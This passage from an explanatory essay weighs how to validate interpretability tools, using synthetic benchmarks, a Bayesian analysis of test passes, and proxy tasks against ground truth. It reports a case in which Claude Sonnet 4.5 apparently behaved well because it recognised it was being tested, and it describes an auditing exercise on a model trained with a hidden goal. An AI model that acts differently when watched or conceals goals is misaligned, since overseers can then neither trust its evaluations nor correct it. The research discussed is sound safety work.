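Failed searches for a variable in a language model are hard to interpret when we don't know whether the model uses that variable. Mueller and colleagues looked for one that records whether to carry a one, as when adding 17 and 25. All the methods performed at chance on Gemma and found only faint signs of the variable in Llama. The methods may have missed it, or the models may add numbers without carrying. The same result on a network trained to carry would count against the methods.

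False positives are just as hard to recognise. In the shared task, one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised its score on swapping a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, warning that such a flexible method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' maps did on random networks. A simpler version, with less capacity to learn the variable, scored the same, which is mildly reassuring.

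### How much a pass should count

Passing a synthetic test is stronger evidence that a tool works on language models when few bad tools pass. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 proposed tools, of which 30 work on language models and 70 don't. If 90% of the working tools and 60% of the others pass an easy synthetic test, 27 good tools and 42 bad ones pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that a tool works from 30% to 39% (27/69), while a failure lowers it to about 10% (3/31).

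The table also includes two other invented tests. One is much better at catching bad tools, and the other contains an artefact, such as uneven gradients, that also makes many good tools fail.

| Test | Good tools that pass | Bad tools that pass | Chance a tool is good after a pass | Chance a tool is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Catches bad tools | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
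| Contains an artefact | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% |

The easy test fits the lower-bound argument, because a failure is informative and a pass changes little. With the artefact, a failure is weaker evidence and lowers the chance only from 30% to 21%.

Passing a second easy test would raise the 39% to 49% if the two tests were independent, but it would add almost nothing if the same weakness lets bad tools pass both. Two InterpBench tasks are far from independent because the same training method produced both networks.

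Researchers can partly measure how often bad tools pass by testing tools they have deliberately broken. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE, and the shuffled version scored the same as the original on two of the metrics. Estimating how often good tools pass is harder, because no tool is known to work on language models.

### Ground truth or usefulness

Google DeepMind's team would judge tools by whether they help with a practical problem. It recommends proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. Its main example is its own research on SAEs. In 2024 the team spent much of its time reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but it couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would make possible. It learned more from practical tests, which, for example, mostly disproved its prediction that classifiers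 built on a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data. The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Its other example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

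Nobody knows how to translate a high score on a synthetic benchmark into success on a real problem, and the same is true of a low reconstruction error. Google DeepMind leaves toy models, GPT-2 Small and purpose-built models off its list of good places to explore because "it's too easy for an investigation to be studying weird quirks". It accepts that good projects can use them but holds those projects to a higher standard.

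Supporters of ground-truth testing can answer that success on a practical task doesn't show why a tool worked. In the Sonnet case, the team notes in its post that the subtracted direction may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so the edit could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but it had no known rate of misbehaviour to compare with the 8%. On a model trained to misbehave at a fixed rate except when it recognises a test, researchers could check whether the edit recovers that rate. *Pando* raises a related concern, that a tool can seem valuable when asking the model would have worked as well.

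Google DeepMind accepts part of this criticism. In its post, it warns that people can optimise too hard for a proxy task, such as by building a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It also advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting first.

Others defend the aim of understanding networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and points to progress on simple, rigorously faithful circuits, including those in weight-sparse transformers. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* also criticises the use of proxy tasks to measure progress. Google DeepMind replies that ambitious work is one reasonable bet among several, but that researchers should also demonstrate its value on tasks. It concedes that undirected research may produce the most important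 insights, but argues that the field already has plenty of it.

The two sides agree most about large models with planted behaviour. Google DeepMind welcomes models trained to have a specific property because they come with a "known ground truth". In an exercise it recommends, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and another group, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. This tests whether tools are useful by checking their results against a known answer, but that answer covers what the model was trained to do, not how it does it. The second group also had access to data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated text search. Comparing the interpretability tools with an ordinary text search of the same documents would show how much the tools added.
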